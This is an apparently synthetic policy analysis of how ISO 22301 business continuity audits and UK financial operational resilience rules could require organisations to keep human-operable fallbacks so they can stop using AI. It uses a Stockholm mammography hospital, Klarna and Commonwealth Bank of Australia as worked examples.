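# Using business continuity standards and audits to require that organisations can still work without AI

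## Why the ability to stop using AI might be made a continuity requirement

Business continuity management is the work an organisation does in advance so that it can keep delivering its services through a disruption, such as a flood, a computer failure or the collapse of a supplier. The international standard ISO 22301 sets requirements for it, and financial regulators in the UK and the EU impose related legal duties. Hospitals, banks and insurers are handing more of their work to AI systems, and some are giving up the staff, older systems and working habits they used before. If they later have to stop using the AI, they may be unable to deliver the service at all. Continuity rules, checked by auditors, might make organisations keep a working alternative.

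### One hospital, one reader fewer

Two radiologists read every screening mammogram at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm until June 2023, when AI software replaced one of them. Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, reports that in the hospital's trial of 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, while one radiologist and the AI found 261. Radiologists no longer work evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. The wait for patients fell from five or six weeks to nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024). Imaging Technology News (2024) quotes Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician, calling the AI "an indispensable part of our screening program". Dembrower meant that as praise, but a continuity planner would worry that the programme might not be able to run without the AI.

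Suppose the hospital had to take the second reading back because the software had developed a fault or the supplier had withdrawn it. The site invites 80,000 women a year and 75 to 80% of them come, so it would need staff for some 60,000 to 64,000 extra readings annually. Such staff are hard to hire, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes a shortage of breast radiologists in Norway and in Europe generally. The new readers would have to be good at reading screening images, a skill that comes from reading a great many of them. They would also need earlier images and the radiographers' notes on symptoms, through a worklist that sends each examination to two people. The hospital would have to know how long women can safely wait while the queue builds up again, and someone would need the authority to order the change and accept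 that queue. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) points out that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody is allowed to pause the system.

The hospital's own staff foresaw much of this. Before the launch, Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees and two outside experts what could go wrong, and reduced their 87 answers to 23 risks in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*. These included a shutdown of the AI, the end of the product's technical life, dependence on the vendor, and junior radiologists never becoming as competent as their seniors because the second reading has gone. One remedy they discussed was for juniors to make "shadow assessments" alongside the normal process. The researchers did not test whether the remedies work.

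S:t Göran is a mild case of dependence on AI. A radiologist still reads every examination and makes the decision, so the department still has the skill. But it is now interested in a version with no human reader at the first stage, which found 246 cancers in the trial. If it adopted that version, returning to work without AI would take much longer.

Reversibility is an organisation's practical ability to stop using an AI system and still deliver the service it supported. It depends on a human-operable fallback, which is a way of delivering the service at a stated minimum level, with people making the decisions and without the lost AI system. The minimum can be well below normal. S:t Göran might, for instance, assign two readers to women with symptoms first and let the others wait.

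### Switching off, changing supplier, and doing the work

Reversibility requires more than the ability to switch a system off. S:t Göran planned to run its software on its own premises, so its IT staff can presumably stop it at any time. Doing so would end any harm the software was causing, but it would leave each mammogram with one reader and would not help the women waiting for a result.

The ability to change supplier is also different from the ability to stop using AI. The hospital buys its software from the developer Lunit, at first under a three-year agreement, according to AuntMinnie's *Lunit collaborates with Swedish hospital on mammography AI study*. Gerigoorian and colleagues considered lock-in irrelevant for this department because the AI's output goes into the hospital's regular image archive. That is a fair argument about replacing one product with another, which would matter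 if a single supplier dropped out, as Anthropic partly did in June 2026 when US export controls forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models. Changing supplier would not help if all the products shared a flaw or if the law banned this use of AI. It also takes time. A researcher quoted by Karolinska Institutet (2023) insists that a hospital choose a system properly tested on images from the same type of mammography equipment. Until the hospital has found and tested one, people have to read the mammograms.

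The ability that matters here is doing the work without AI, which an organisation can lack even if it has an off switch and three competing suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a proposal for bringing AI under financial resilience rules, distinguishes three kinds of dependency. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort. It is "degradable" if the service could drop back to a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, within the disruption the firm may allow. It is "irreducible" if there is no viable fallback. A firm could therefore correctly label a dependency substitutable even if nobody left at the firm knows how to do the job.

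### How organisations lose the ability

When an organisation loses the ability to work without AI, usually nobody has decided to give it up. Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company, launched a customer service chatbot in early 2024 and claims that it does the work of 800 full-time agents. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 with no layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year anyway. A team that loses people at that rate and hires nobody halves in about three years. By Klarna's figures, headcount had already fallen 49% since the end of 2022. Employees stay five years on average, so by 2029 or so a typical leaver will never have worked at the company without the chatbot. These figures cover the whole firm and don't prove that Klarna would be unable to answer its customers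 without AI, but they show how far a company can move in that direction without dismissing anyone.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports instead that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. A month later the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, a spokesperson concedes that the bank should have been "more thorough" in assessing which roles it needed. The AI had not failed, but the bank had misjudged how much of the work still needed people. It could repair the mistake because those people were still within reach, whereas a year later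 it would probably have had to train new staff.

Retiring old systems has the same effect but gets less news coverage. Shelby imagines a bank that replaces a rules engine for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the bank then decommissions the rules engine and keeps no other non-AI path, a critical service has an irreducible dependency on the model. Shelby also describes a firm that keeps a staffed contact centre as a fallback for its AI assistant, but is then tempted to cut the centre below the size needed for that role. Even where staff and systems remain, people can stop practising the work without AI, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects their unaided skill.

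*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices could add up to a perhaps irreversible loss of human influence. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI becomes the more competitive option, firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand over control. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment", and the resulting shortage of skill makes the handover more necessary. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Obedient AI would not prevent it either, because the people and organisations it acts for are choosing each step.

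One can accept that a single organisation may become unable to stop using AI without accepting that society as a whole will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. But a hospital with no second reader can become unable to stop using even today's software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that delegation alone does not amount to permanent loss, because people may keep their decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The ability to stop using AI keeps those replacement options usable in each organisation.

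Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Keeping a radiologist on the payroll who may never be needed is such a sacrifice. A hospital or bank that keeps a fallback voluntarily bears a cost that its competitors avoid, which is an argument for making it a requirement. But that cost is also a reason to expect that many organisations will look for the cheapest arrangement that passes an audit.

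### Who prepares, who checks and who pays

An organisation manages its own continuity at its own expense, and poor preparation may have no consequences until something breaks. North Somerset Council's *What business continuity management (BCM) is* asks local businesses whether they could survive if their main premises were out of use for a week, if they had no computers or telephones, or if a quarter of their staff were off sick. The standard ISO 22301, *Security and resilience* (2019), sets out a business continuity management system, meaning the policies, analyses, plans, exercises and reviews by which an organisation prepares to keep working. The system's stated purpose is to manage an organisation's "overall ability to continue to operate during disruptions". One of the analyses, the business impact analysis, establishes which activities matter most, how fast harm grows when they stop,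 and what they depend on.

Certification is optional, according to a brochure on the standard by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019). ISO writes the requirements but does not issue certificates. A certification body, usually a private firm, audits the organisation and issues a certificate once the organisation has demonstrated conformity. The organisation hires the auditors, Kline notes in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, and so pays for its own audit. If the auditors find a practice that does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity, which the organisation has to correct. An organisation that fails to do so can lose its certificate, and may then lose customers that require one.

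An organisation pays its own internal auditors, who may be staff or come from an outside firm. A bank's board usually controls the appointment, to give the auditors some independence from the managers they examine. Klarna's *Annual report*, for example, lists appointing and dismissing the internal auditor among the board's duties. The auditor reports bad findings to the board and management, which may embarrass them, but they decide what to do and the auditor cannot overrule them.

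Supervision is the check with legal force. A public authority oversees licensed firms, as the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority does Klarna's bank. In the UK, financial firms fund their supervisors through compulsory fees. Supervisors enforce operational resilience regulation, among other rules, which requires firms to keep important services running through severe disruption. Under the UK version, as Shelby describes it, a firm identifies its important business services and sets an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it may allow. It maps the people, systems and suppliers behind the service and must show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If a firm falls short, supervisors can order it to fix the problems, fine it, restrict its business or, in extreme cases, revoke its licence.

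### Why these tools are candidates, and two doubts

The main reason to use business continuity standards and audits is that they already exist. Continuity managers already have to consider what happens when a resource becomes unavailable, and an AI system is a resource. Auditors already visit organisations and report to their boards. A new duty to keep a fallback that people can operate could be added to this system without creating a new agency or profession.

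Certification to the business continuity standard ISO 22301 would, on its own, reach few of the organisations that are handing work to AI. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 4,595 ISO 22301 certificates worldwide, covering 11,387 sites. The quality management standard ISO 9001 has 1,474,118 certificates, about 320 times as many. The number of ISO 22301 certificates has grown from the 2,205 that ISO counted in its 2020 survey, but the growth is only approximate because the two surveys gathered their data differently. Organisations can also follow the standard without paying for a certificate. Regulation covers whole sectors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, has applied to financial firms since January 2025, but it does not apply to S:t Göran, which is a hospital.

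The first doubt is whether the existing rules cover this loss. Shelby argues that they do in principle, since a UK firm must map and test any AI system that supports an important business service, just as it would a database. But continuity rules start from a disruption, and an organisation loses reversibility while nothing is disrupted, as at S:t Göran, where the queue vanished. The rules also tend to measure failure in hours of outage, whereas an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby calls this silent degradation, and a tolerance that counts only downtime would miss it. ISO 22301 also leaves a lot to the organisation, which develops continuity to match the impact that it "may or may not accept", so a board that is content to depend on its AI might conclude that it has nothing to fix.

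The other doubt is whether the checks would detect a missing fallback. Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced" is not a control, and that human oversight counts only if people staff the manual path, remain competent to work without the AI and practise doing so often enough. Liu and colleagues add that fallback procedures have to work under real operating pressure, when the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere. An auditor cannot check any of this by reading a continuity plan. S:t Göran could write "a second radiologist will read the images" in its plan even if it had no second radiologist to call.

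## How ISO 22301 works and where an AI fallback requirement would fit

The current edition of ISO 22301, published in 2019, does not mention AI, but its requirements are general enough to cover anything a service needs to run. BSI's *BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2019), the British edition of the standard, defines a resource broadly enough to cover both an AI system and the skill of the people who used to do its work. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, each marked by the word "shall". An organisation can decline to follow a recommendation, marked by "should", and still conform. A duty to keep a human-operable fallback would therefore have to be a new "shall" requirement or follow from an existing one.

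Suppose Capio S:t Göran, the Stockholm hospital where AI software replaced one of two radiologists, applied ISO 22301 to its breast screening.

### Scope and competence

Under clause 4, the hospital considers the issues that affect it, the parties with an interest in its services, and the laws it must follow. It then writes a scope that states which services and parts of the organisation the continuity system covers, and it must explain anything it leaves out. *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025), by the certification body ISOQAR, explains that all the dependencies of a service in scope are also in scope, even if the scope statement does not name them. Its example is a manufacturer whose raw materials, deliveries and support functions come into scope along with the product. In the same way, if the hospital's scope includes breast screening, it also includes the AI reader.

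An AI dependency can be in scope without the continuity team knowing it exists. S:t Göran ran a trial of its software and signed a contract for it, so the software would be easy to list. But a supplier might add an AI feature to an image archive the hospital has used for years, or an employee might draft letters to patients with a chatbot on a private account. Neither would involve a new contract that could alert the continuity manager.

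Clause 7.2 covers competence, which ISO defines as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". The organisation must determine what competence people need if their work affects its continuity performance, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. Taken literally, this applies to a radiologist who would take over the second reading, since the fallback depends on how well that person reads. ISOQAR describes the clause more narrowly, as covering people who do work for the continuity management system itself. Under that interpretation, the hospital might train its continuity manager and incident team but overlook the fallback readers. Even under the literal interpretation, someone who last did the work by hand five years ago could qualify, because experience is enough to show competence and the clause does not require that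 experience to be recent.

### Business impact analysis and risk assessment

The hospital should identify any AI dependency when it carries out the analysis in clause 8.2. It first decides which kinds of harm matter, such as late diagnoses. It then lists the activities behind each service and estimates how the harm from interrupting each one grows over time. This gives the maximum tolerable period of disruption, the time after which the harm becomes unacceptable. Within that period, the hospital sets a recovery time objective, the target time for resuming the activity at a stated minimum capacity. It then identifies the most urgent activities, the resources they need, and the suppliers and other activities they depend on. In the risk assessment, the hospital starts from this list and works out what could interrupt each urgent activity, how serious each risk is, and which risks it needs to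 address.

In *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026), published by Risk and Resilience Hub, the resilience consultant Saúl Varela argues that a business impact analysis (BIA) often lists too few dependencies when AI is involved. The usual questionnaire covers what a process needs to function. Varela would add what the AI needs to function reliably, which includes the model version, the data it draws on, its instructions, the systems it connects to and the quality of its inputs. A change in any of these can alter the AI's behaviour without any visible failure. Varela gives no survey data on how many organisations miss these dependencies, but the omission is plausible because a supplier can change the model version without changing the product's name, price or interface.

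The table below shows a bad and a good way S:t Göran might fill in its analysis. The standard does not prescribe a format, and both columns are illustrations.

| Item | Entry that hides the dependency | Entry that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Reading of screening images | First reading by a radiologist, second reading by AI |
| Technology | Image archive and workstations | The same, plus the AI product, its version and its settings |
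| Data | Mammograms | Mammograms from the types of equipment on which the hospital tested the AI |
| Suppliers | Archive supplier | The same, plus the AI developer and the date the contract ends |
| Signs of failure | System unavailable | System unavailable, or the share of women it flags moves outside a set range |
| People | One radiologist per examination | The same, plus the second readers needed without AI, the number available, and when each last did the work |
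| Authority | IT manager | A named person who may suspend the AI and accept the resulting queue |

The row on people matters most for reversibility and is the easiest to get wrong while still following the standard's text. Clause 8.2 requires the hospital to determine the resources that support an urgent activity. Today those are one radiologist and the AI, so an entry naming both would be accurate, but it would leave out the second radiologist the hospital no longer has. The question of a second radiologist only arises at the next step, when the hospital chooses how it would cope.

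The recovery time objective also suits AI poorly, because the hospital sets it for restoring a minimum capacity, which it could define as a number of examinations a day without mentioning accuracy. Risk and Resilience Hub notes that an organisation can bring an AI system back online within its target time and still be unable to trust it. Varela therefore recommends recording the last trusted state of the AI, including its version, its configuration and the checks it must pass before it is used again. Nothing in the standard prevents this. A hospital that includes accuracy as well as volume in its minimum level of service could treat a rise in missed cancers as a disruption, even while the software is running normally.

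### Strategies and plans

Under clause 8.3, the hospital uses the results of the analysis to identify and choose solutions. For S:t Göran, these might be an agreement to borrow readers from another hospital, or a rule that women with symptoms get two readers first. The hospital chooses solutions based on whether they would restore the activity in time and at the agreed capacity, how much risk it is willing to take, and their costs and benefits. It then works out what resources each solution needs. The standard's list of resource types to consider starts with people, followed by data, buildings, equipment, computer systems, transport, money and suppliers.

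Clause 8.3.5 comes closest to requiring a real fallback. It requires the organisation to implement and maintain the solutions it has selected "so they can be activated when needed". If S:t Göran selected borrowed readers as its solution but never made the agreement, it would breach this clause even if its written plan was good. But the duty covers only the solutions an organisation selects, so a hospital that never selects a human fallback has no duty to maintain one.

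Clause 8.4 covers the plans. The organisation names response teams with deputies, and the members need the authority and competence for their roles. It sets thresholds for starting the response and writes procedures for delivering the service at the agreed capacity. A threshold is simple to choose for a flood or a power cut, but for an AI system that is getting worse, the hospital would need a figure, such as the share of women flagged, and someone to watch it. Risk and Resilience Hub adds that manual procedures usually assume the previous system's results were correct. If the AI had been missing cancers for ten days, those results would need checking too, so the plan should say how far back the replacement readers must re-read. Each plan must also be available when and where people need it, so staff must be able to find it even when an AI assistant is down.

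### Exercises, evaluation, audit and review

Clause 8.5 requires a programme of exercises and tests at planned intervals and after significant changes. Each exercise starts from a scenario with defined aims and ends in a report with recommendations, which the organisation must act on. The clause does not set a frequency or require anyone to switch a system off, so managers talking through an imaginary outage might count as an exercise. But the exercises must together, over time, validate the chosen solutions, and an auditor could reasonably argue that managers cannot validate a second reader's skill by discussing it.

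Clause 8.6 requires the organisation to evaluate whether its analysis, solutions and plans are still suitable and effective, using exercise results and reports on past incidents. It must also evaluate the continuity capabilities of relevant suppliers. S:t Göran, for example, would want to know how its AI developer announces new versions and how long it would support old ones. The evaluation could also show that the impact analysis still describes an earlier version of the product.

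Internal audit, in clause 9.2, checks whether the system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether people carry it out. The organisation must choose auditors in a way that keeps the audit objective. ISOQAR notes that a single audit need not cover the whole system, provided that the audit programme does. Under clause 9.3, top management then reviews the audit results, the impact analysis, the evaluations and any near misses, and decides on any changes to the scope, the solutions or the plans. If the number of available second readers had fallen from six to two, managers should learn of it at this review, although they may have approved the savings that caused the fall.

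An organisation could follow all these steps and still be unable to work without AI. The text has four possible gaps, some wider than others.

### The organisation chooses its own scope

A hospital could certify its emergency department and leave out breast screening. ISOQAR lists several acceptable ways to limit the scope, such as covering only some products or leaving out one of low value to the organisation. A customer who sees the certificate without reading the scope statement could wrongly assume it covers the whole organisation.

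The gap is narrower once a service is in scope. If the hospital included breast screening, it could not exclude the AI, because the screening depends on it. Outsourcing the AI would not exclude it either, because under the standard's definitions an outsourced function stays within the management system even though the supplier is outside it.

The text also forbids exclusions from scope that affect the organisation's ability and responsibility to provide continuity, as determined by its impact analysis or risk assessment and by legal requirements. This is partly circular, because ISOQAR describes the impact analysis as covering the activities within scope. An excluded service may therefore never go through the analysis that would show it should have been included. Only the legal requirements are wholly outside the organisation's control.

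### The fallback can be another AI

Clause 8.3 does not require organisations to prefer people to machines as a fallback. A bank whose AI assistant answers customers could sign a contract with a second AI supplier, show that it can switch within two hours, and meet its recovery time objective. This would probably cost less than a staffed contact centre, but the bank would still have nobody who could do the work.

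A second supplier is a sensible solution if the only risk the bank has written down is that the first supplier fails. If the bank has also listed a flaw that both suppliers share, or a legal ban, it has to find something else. An auditor could ask why such a risk is missing, but the organisation decides which risks need treatment, and the standard has no list of mandatory scenarios. The simplest way to close this gap would be to specify a scenario in which no AI is available for the task.

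### Skill can disappear without a disruption

ISO defines a disruption as an incident that causes an "unplanned, negative deviation from the expected delivery of products and services". A gradual loss of staff skills does not fit this definition, because customers get the service they expect until the AI stops working.

Several duties in the standard apply even when there is no disruption. The organisation must review its impact analysis at planned intervals and after significant changes, and S:t Göran's replacement of half its readers was surely significant. Clause 8.1 also requires it to review the consequences of unintended changes and reduce any harmful effects where necessary. A slow decline in skill is a good example of such a change. The definition of a resource includes skills, so a reviewer who found that a needed skill had disappeared would have grounds to object.

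An organisation may not notice that its staff are losing the ability to work without AI, because it judges for itself which changes are significant and no single resignation is likely to seem so. An annual review will find the decline only if it measures unaided skill, for example by testing staff without the AI. The standard requires evidence of competence, but not evidence of this kind. The existing text is probably enough to make an organisation reconsider its fallback when it introduces AI, but much less likely to do so in the years that follow.

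### Recovery leads back to the AI

Clause 8.4.5 requires documented processes for returning activities from the temporary measures adopted during and after a disruption. If AI is the normal way of working, doing the work by hand is the temporary measure. The planner then aims to get the AI running again, and people only have to keep up the manual work until it is.

ISO 22301 sets no minimum time that a fallback must be able to run. The maximum tolerable period of disruption limits only how long a service may be down. For S:t Göran, the second reading amounts to roughly 1,200 examinations a week. Colleagues working overtime might manage that for two weeks, but they could not keep it up for a year. A plan built around a two-week outage could therefore satisfy every clause of the standard and still be useless if the hospital had to give up the software permanently.

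ISO 22301 refers to restoring business activities but does not say that they must return to the same technology. An organisation could therefore plan for a permanent return to human work, with a recruitment schedule and a reduced service in the meantime. Because the standard does not require such a plan, an AI fallback requirement would need to set a minimum time that the organisation can work without AI, or at least require a plan for the case where the AI is not restored.

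### What the AI management standard adds

ISO also has a management system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which Risk and Resilience Hub describes as governing an organisation's AI policies, risk assessments and oversight. On Varela's reading, it does not tell an organisation what to do when an AI system that its processes depend on degrades or fails without anyone noticing, or how to restore a capability it can trust. Varela classes that as continuity work, which a certified organisation might think it has already dealt with. Varela has a reason to emphasise this gap, having written a methodology for filling it.

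ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether an organisation manages its AI well, whereas ISO 22301 is about whether it can keep its services going. A bank with excellent oversight of its AI assistant and a second AI supplier as its fallback could hold both certificates and still be unable to serve customers without AI. ISO/IEC 42001 could help with the earlier problem of finding dependencies, because an organisation has to know which AI systems it uses before it can assess their risks. Its continuity manager could work from the same list of systems, though that list would omit chatbots that employees use through private accounts.

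### Revisions in progress

ISO's security and resilience committee is revising ISO 22301 and several related documents, so the text is open to change. National standards bodies approved the revision of ISO 22301 in a vote that ended on 20 November 2025, according to a status table from the Japanese Standards Association (*ISO/TC292 規格開発状況資料*, 2026). The third edition then became a committee draft, which the committee's members review among themselves. Their comment period closed on 10 May 2026 (ISO 2026), and in June 2026 ISO still listed the document as a committee draft. The next stage would be a draft international standard, on which national bodies vote and the public can usually comment.

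At the pace of the previous revision, the third edition would appear about ten months after its vote opens. Voting on the previous draft ran from 3 January to 28 March 2019, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST (2020), and ISO published the standard in October. Comments on a draft can still have an effect. The evaluation of continuity plans and capabilities was part of clause 9 in the 2019 draft and became clause 8.6 in the published standard. But adding a new duty would be a bigger step than moving a requirement between clauses, and the 2019 revision clarified requirements without adding any, according to its foreword.

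No public description of the third edition mentions AI. The abstract on ISO's page matches the scope of the 2019 edition word for word. This is weak evidence that the draft omits AI, since an abstract this general would probably stay the same even if the committee added a clause on it.

The other documents contain guidance, so an organisation could ignore them and keep its certificate. They can still influence how auditors and consultants interpret the requirements:

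- **ISO 22313** explains how to apply ISO 22301. National bodies decided in 2025 to leave it unchanged, according to JSA, but a revision began on 28 April 2026, as ISO (2026) records. Drafting has only just started, which makes this a good place to propose worked examples of AI dependencies.
- **ISO 22331** covers continuity strategies and solutions. The comment period on its committee draft has closed, according to ISO. It could explain when a second AI supplier is an adequate fallback and when it is not.
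- **ISO 22333** is a new document, proposed by Germany. It provides a reference model of the processes in a continuity management system, according to ISO (2026). The British draft for comment, BSI's *BS ISO 22333* (2026), came out on 27 March 2026. Since its model follows ISO 22301, it is an unlikely source of new duties.
- **ISO 22316** covers organisational resilience more generally. Resilience First (2026), a membership body whose own model is the source of the new approach, reports that the draft introduces indicators, thresholds and explicit stress testing under severe conditions. It expected publication by November 2026.

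The published summaries of these four do not mention AI either. The stress testing in ISO 22316 is the most promising addition, because withdrawing an AI system is an obvious severe condition to test. A threshold could be the number of staff who can work without it. But organisations would choose their own tests, and some might prefer easier ones.

Advice on recording AI dependencies would fit most naturally in ISO/TS 22317, the guidance on business impact analysis. According to JSA's table, national bodies reviewed it in 2025 and left it unchanged. Advice on preserving skills might fit in ISO/TS 22330, the guidance on the people side of continuity, which was under review until March 2026.

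### The climate amendment as a precedent

ISO can also change its standards without waiting for a new edition. In February 2024, it published an amendment to ISO 22301 on climate change (ISO, 2024). ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees its committees, had decided to add the same text to all management system standards that contain requirements. The text, as reproduced by JSA, adds the sentence "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue" to clause 4.1, and a note to clause 4.2 that interested parties can have requirements related to climate change.

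The new sentence requires an organisation to decide whether climate change is relevant. If it decides that it is not, the amendment requires nothing further, not even a written record of the reasoning. The note creates no duty. If climate change is relevant, older clauses require the organisation to consider it when setting the scope and planning the system, and require management to consider any changes in it at its reviews. An organisation can do all this without taking any physical precautions against, for example, flooding.

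An equivalent sentence on AI might require an organisation to determine whether dependence on AI is a relevant issue. It would reach far more organisations than a change to ISO 22301 alone, since it would also appear in widely used standards such as ISO 9001. Managers would have to give an answer that an auditor could challenge. A bank that uses AI to handle most of its customer service would find it hard to answer "no". But if it answered "yes", it could still choose its own remedy, including another AI.

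A stronger duty would have to go in clause 8 of ISO 22301, where organisations choose and test their continuity solutions. According to the foreword, this clause now contains almost all the requirements specific to business continuity. Text that ISO adds to every management standard at once cannot easily go there, because quality and environmental standards have no equivalent list of continuity solutions. The climate route is therefore a good way to make many organisations consider their dependence on AI, but it is poorly suited to making them keep a fallback.

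### Adding the duty from outside

An organisation can add a fallback requirement to its own continuity system even if ISO changes nothing. Internal auditors must check an organisation against its own continuity requirements as well as the standard's. If a board adopted a rule that every urgent activity using AI needs a fallback that people can operate, internal auditors would have to check whether the organisation follows it. However, the board could drop the rule when it became expensive.

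Customers could also ask for an AI fallback in their contracts. Under clause 4.2, an organisation must determine which requirements of its customers and other interested parties are relevant to its continuity system. A health authority that buys screening services has enough bargaining power to insist on a fallback, but an individual bank customer does not.

Legal requirements have the firmest place in ISO 22301. An organisation must identify the legal and regulatory requirements that concern the continuity of its services, take them into account in its continuity system, and evaluate whether it complies. It may not avoid them through its choice of the system's scope. If a law required banks to be able to serve their customers without AI, a bank certified to ISO 22301 would have to build that requirement into its continuity system and could no longer treat dependence on AI as an acceptable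 impact.

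## What operational resilience regulators already demand

Financial regulators in the UK, the EU and Australia have not required firms to be able to work without AI, though parts of their rules come close. Those rules cover AI systems that support important services, but they are less clear on whether a firm must keep people who can do the AI's work or can rely on a second system.

### The UK rules, step by step

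The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of UK banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers. Their operational resilience rules follow the same steps, and the PRA explains its version in supervisory statement SS1/21. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet them in full.

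Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud, and no payment leaves until the model or an analyst has cleared it. The bank first identifies its important business services, which are services to outside users whose disruption could threaten the bank or the stability of the financial system. Making payments would be on the list. The PRA does not want firms to list internal services such as fraud screening separately, but the rules still cover the screening. In the PRA's example, a trade cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it, so the staff and systems that give the clearance have to be resilient, even though the department is not an important business service. The FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* requires the bank to review its list at least once a year, and sooner if its business or market changes materially.

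The board then approves an impact tolerance for each service. The tolerance always includes a length of time and can also include a volume or value of transactions. The board has to assume that a disruption has already happened, whatever its cause or likelihood, so it cannot justify a looser tolerance by its belief that its AI supplier will never fail. A firm that answers to both regulators may need two tolerances for one service. The PRA gives the example of a securities custodian whose customers would suffer after six hours of disruption, but whose own soundness would be at risk only after eight.

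Next, the bank maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind the service, including anything suppliers provide, and considers what would happen if each became unavailable. It updates the map at least once a year. Like the business impact analysis in ISO 22301, the map describes the service as it runs today, so it will not include analysts who have left the bank.

The bank must also test regularly whether it can stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Suppose it can tolerate 10,000 payments waiting at the end of a day. The model normally stops 1,000 payments a day for checking, and 20 analysts clear 50 each. If the model fails, the bank goes back to an older set of fixed rules, which stops 5,000 a day. The analysts still clear only 1,000, so 4,000 payments are waiting after one day and 8,000 after two. The bank would pass a two-day test but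 fail on the third day, with 12,000 waiting. The PRA suggests that firms can make a scenario more severe by making a resource unavailable for longer. For AI, extending the outage is a good way to test whether a fallback can last or is only a stopgap.

The PRA also suggests basing scenarios on past incidents, and Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 gives a realistic length for an outage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how AI systems can be halted, reports that the withdrawal began on 12 June and that access returned in stages until 1 July. After those 19 days, the bank in the example would have 76,000 payments waiting. But other companies' models kept running, so a bank with a second supplier could have passed this test without any extra analysts.

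If testing shows the bank cannot stay within its tolerance, it must plan and carry out improvements. The bank also writes a self-assessment for the board to approve. This lists the bank's services, tolerances and tests, the scenarios in which the bank would exceed a tolerance, and what it is doing about them.

The UK rules cover silent degradation, as in Shelby's example of a credit model that loses accuracy when a firm starts using it on a new kind of customer. Under SS1/21, a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance, and firms should test for a loss of integrity as well as a loss of availability. The PRA also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it. But the PRA does not set a numerical limit, so the bank has to decide how many frauds its fraud model may miss before the payments service counts as disrupted, and it needs a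 way to count them.

The PRA also leaves firms some ways to avoid a hard test. A test can be a paper-based assessment. Tests should not pose a material risk of disrupting the service, which gives managers an argument against ever switching the model off. A board may decide that failing in a particular scenario is acceptable if it can explain why to supervisors. The PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse, but it allows that "rapid technological change" may be a reason why a firm cannot yet stay within its tolerance. A bank that had just replaced its analysts with AI might try to use this exception.

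### Leaving a supplier, and supervising the largest ones

An exit plan sets out how a firm would leave a supplier. Another PRA statement, SS2/21, covers these plans, including for stressed exits, where the supplier's failure or sudden withdrawal forces the firm to leave. For material outsourcing, the PRA expects contracts to require both the firm and the supplier to have contingency plans and test them. It also suggests that firms include supplier failure in their test scenarios. The firm may bring the service in-house, move it to another supplier or continue it some other way, and the PRA has no preferred option. A bank could therefore make a proper exit by replacing one AI supplier with another, even if none of its staff could screen a payment without AI.

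Exit plans work less well when hundreds of firms depend on the same supplier and would all have to leave at once. The UK therefore has a separate regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then directly oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) dates the start of the regime to 1 January 2025. The Treasury designated no suppliers in the first 18 months.

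The first four critical third parties designated by the Treasury were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's UK company. UK financial regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but oversight covers only specific systemic services, which may not include those models.

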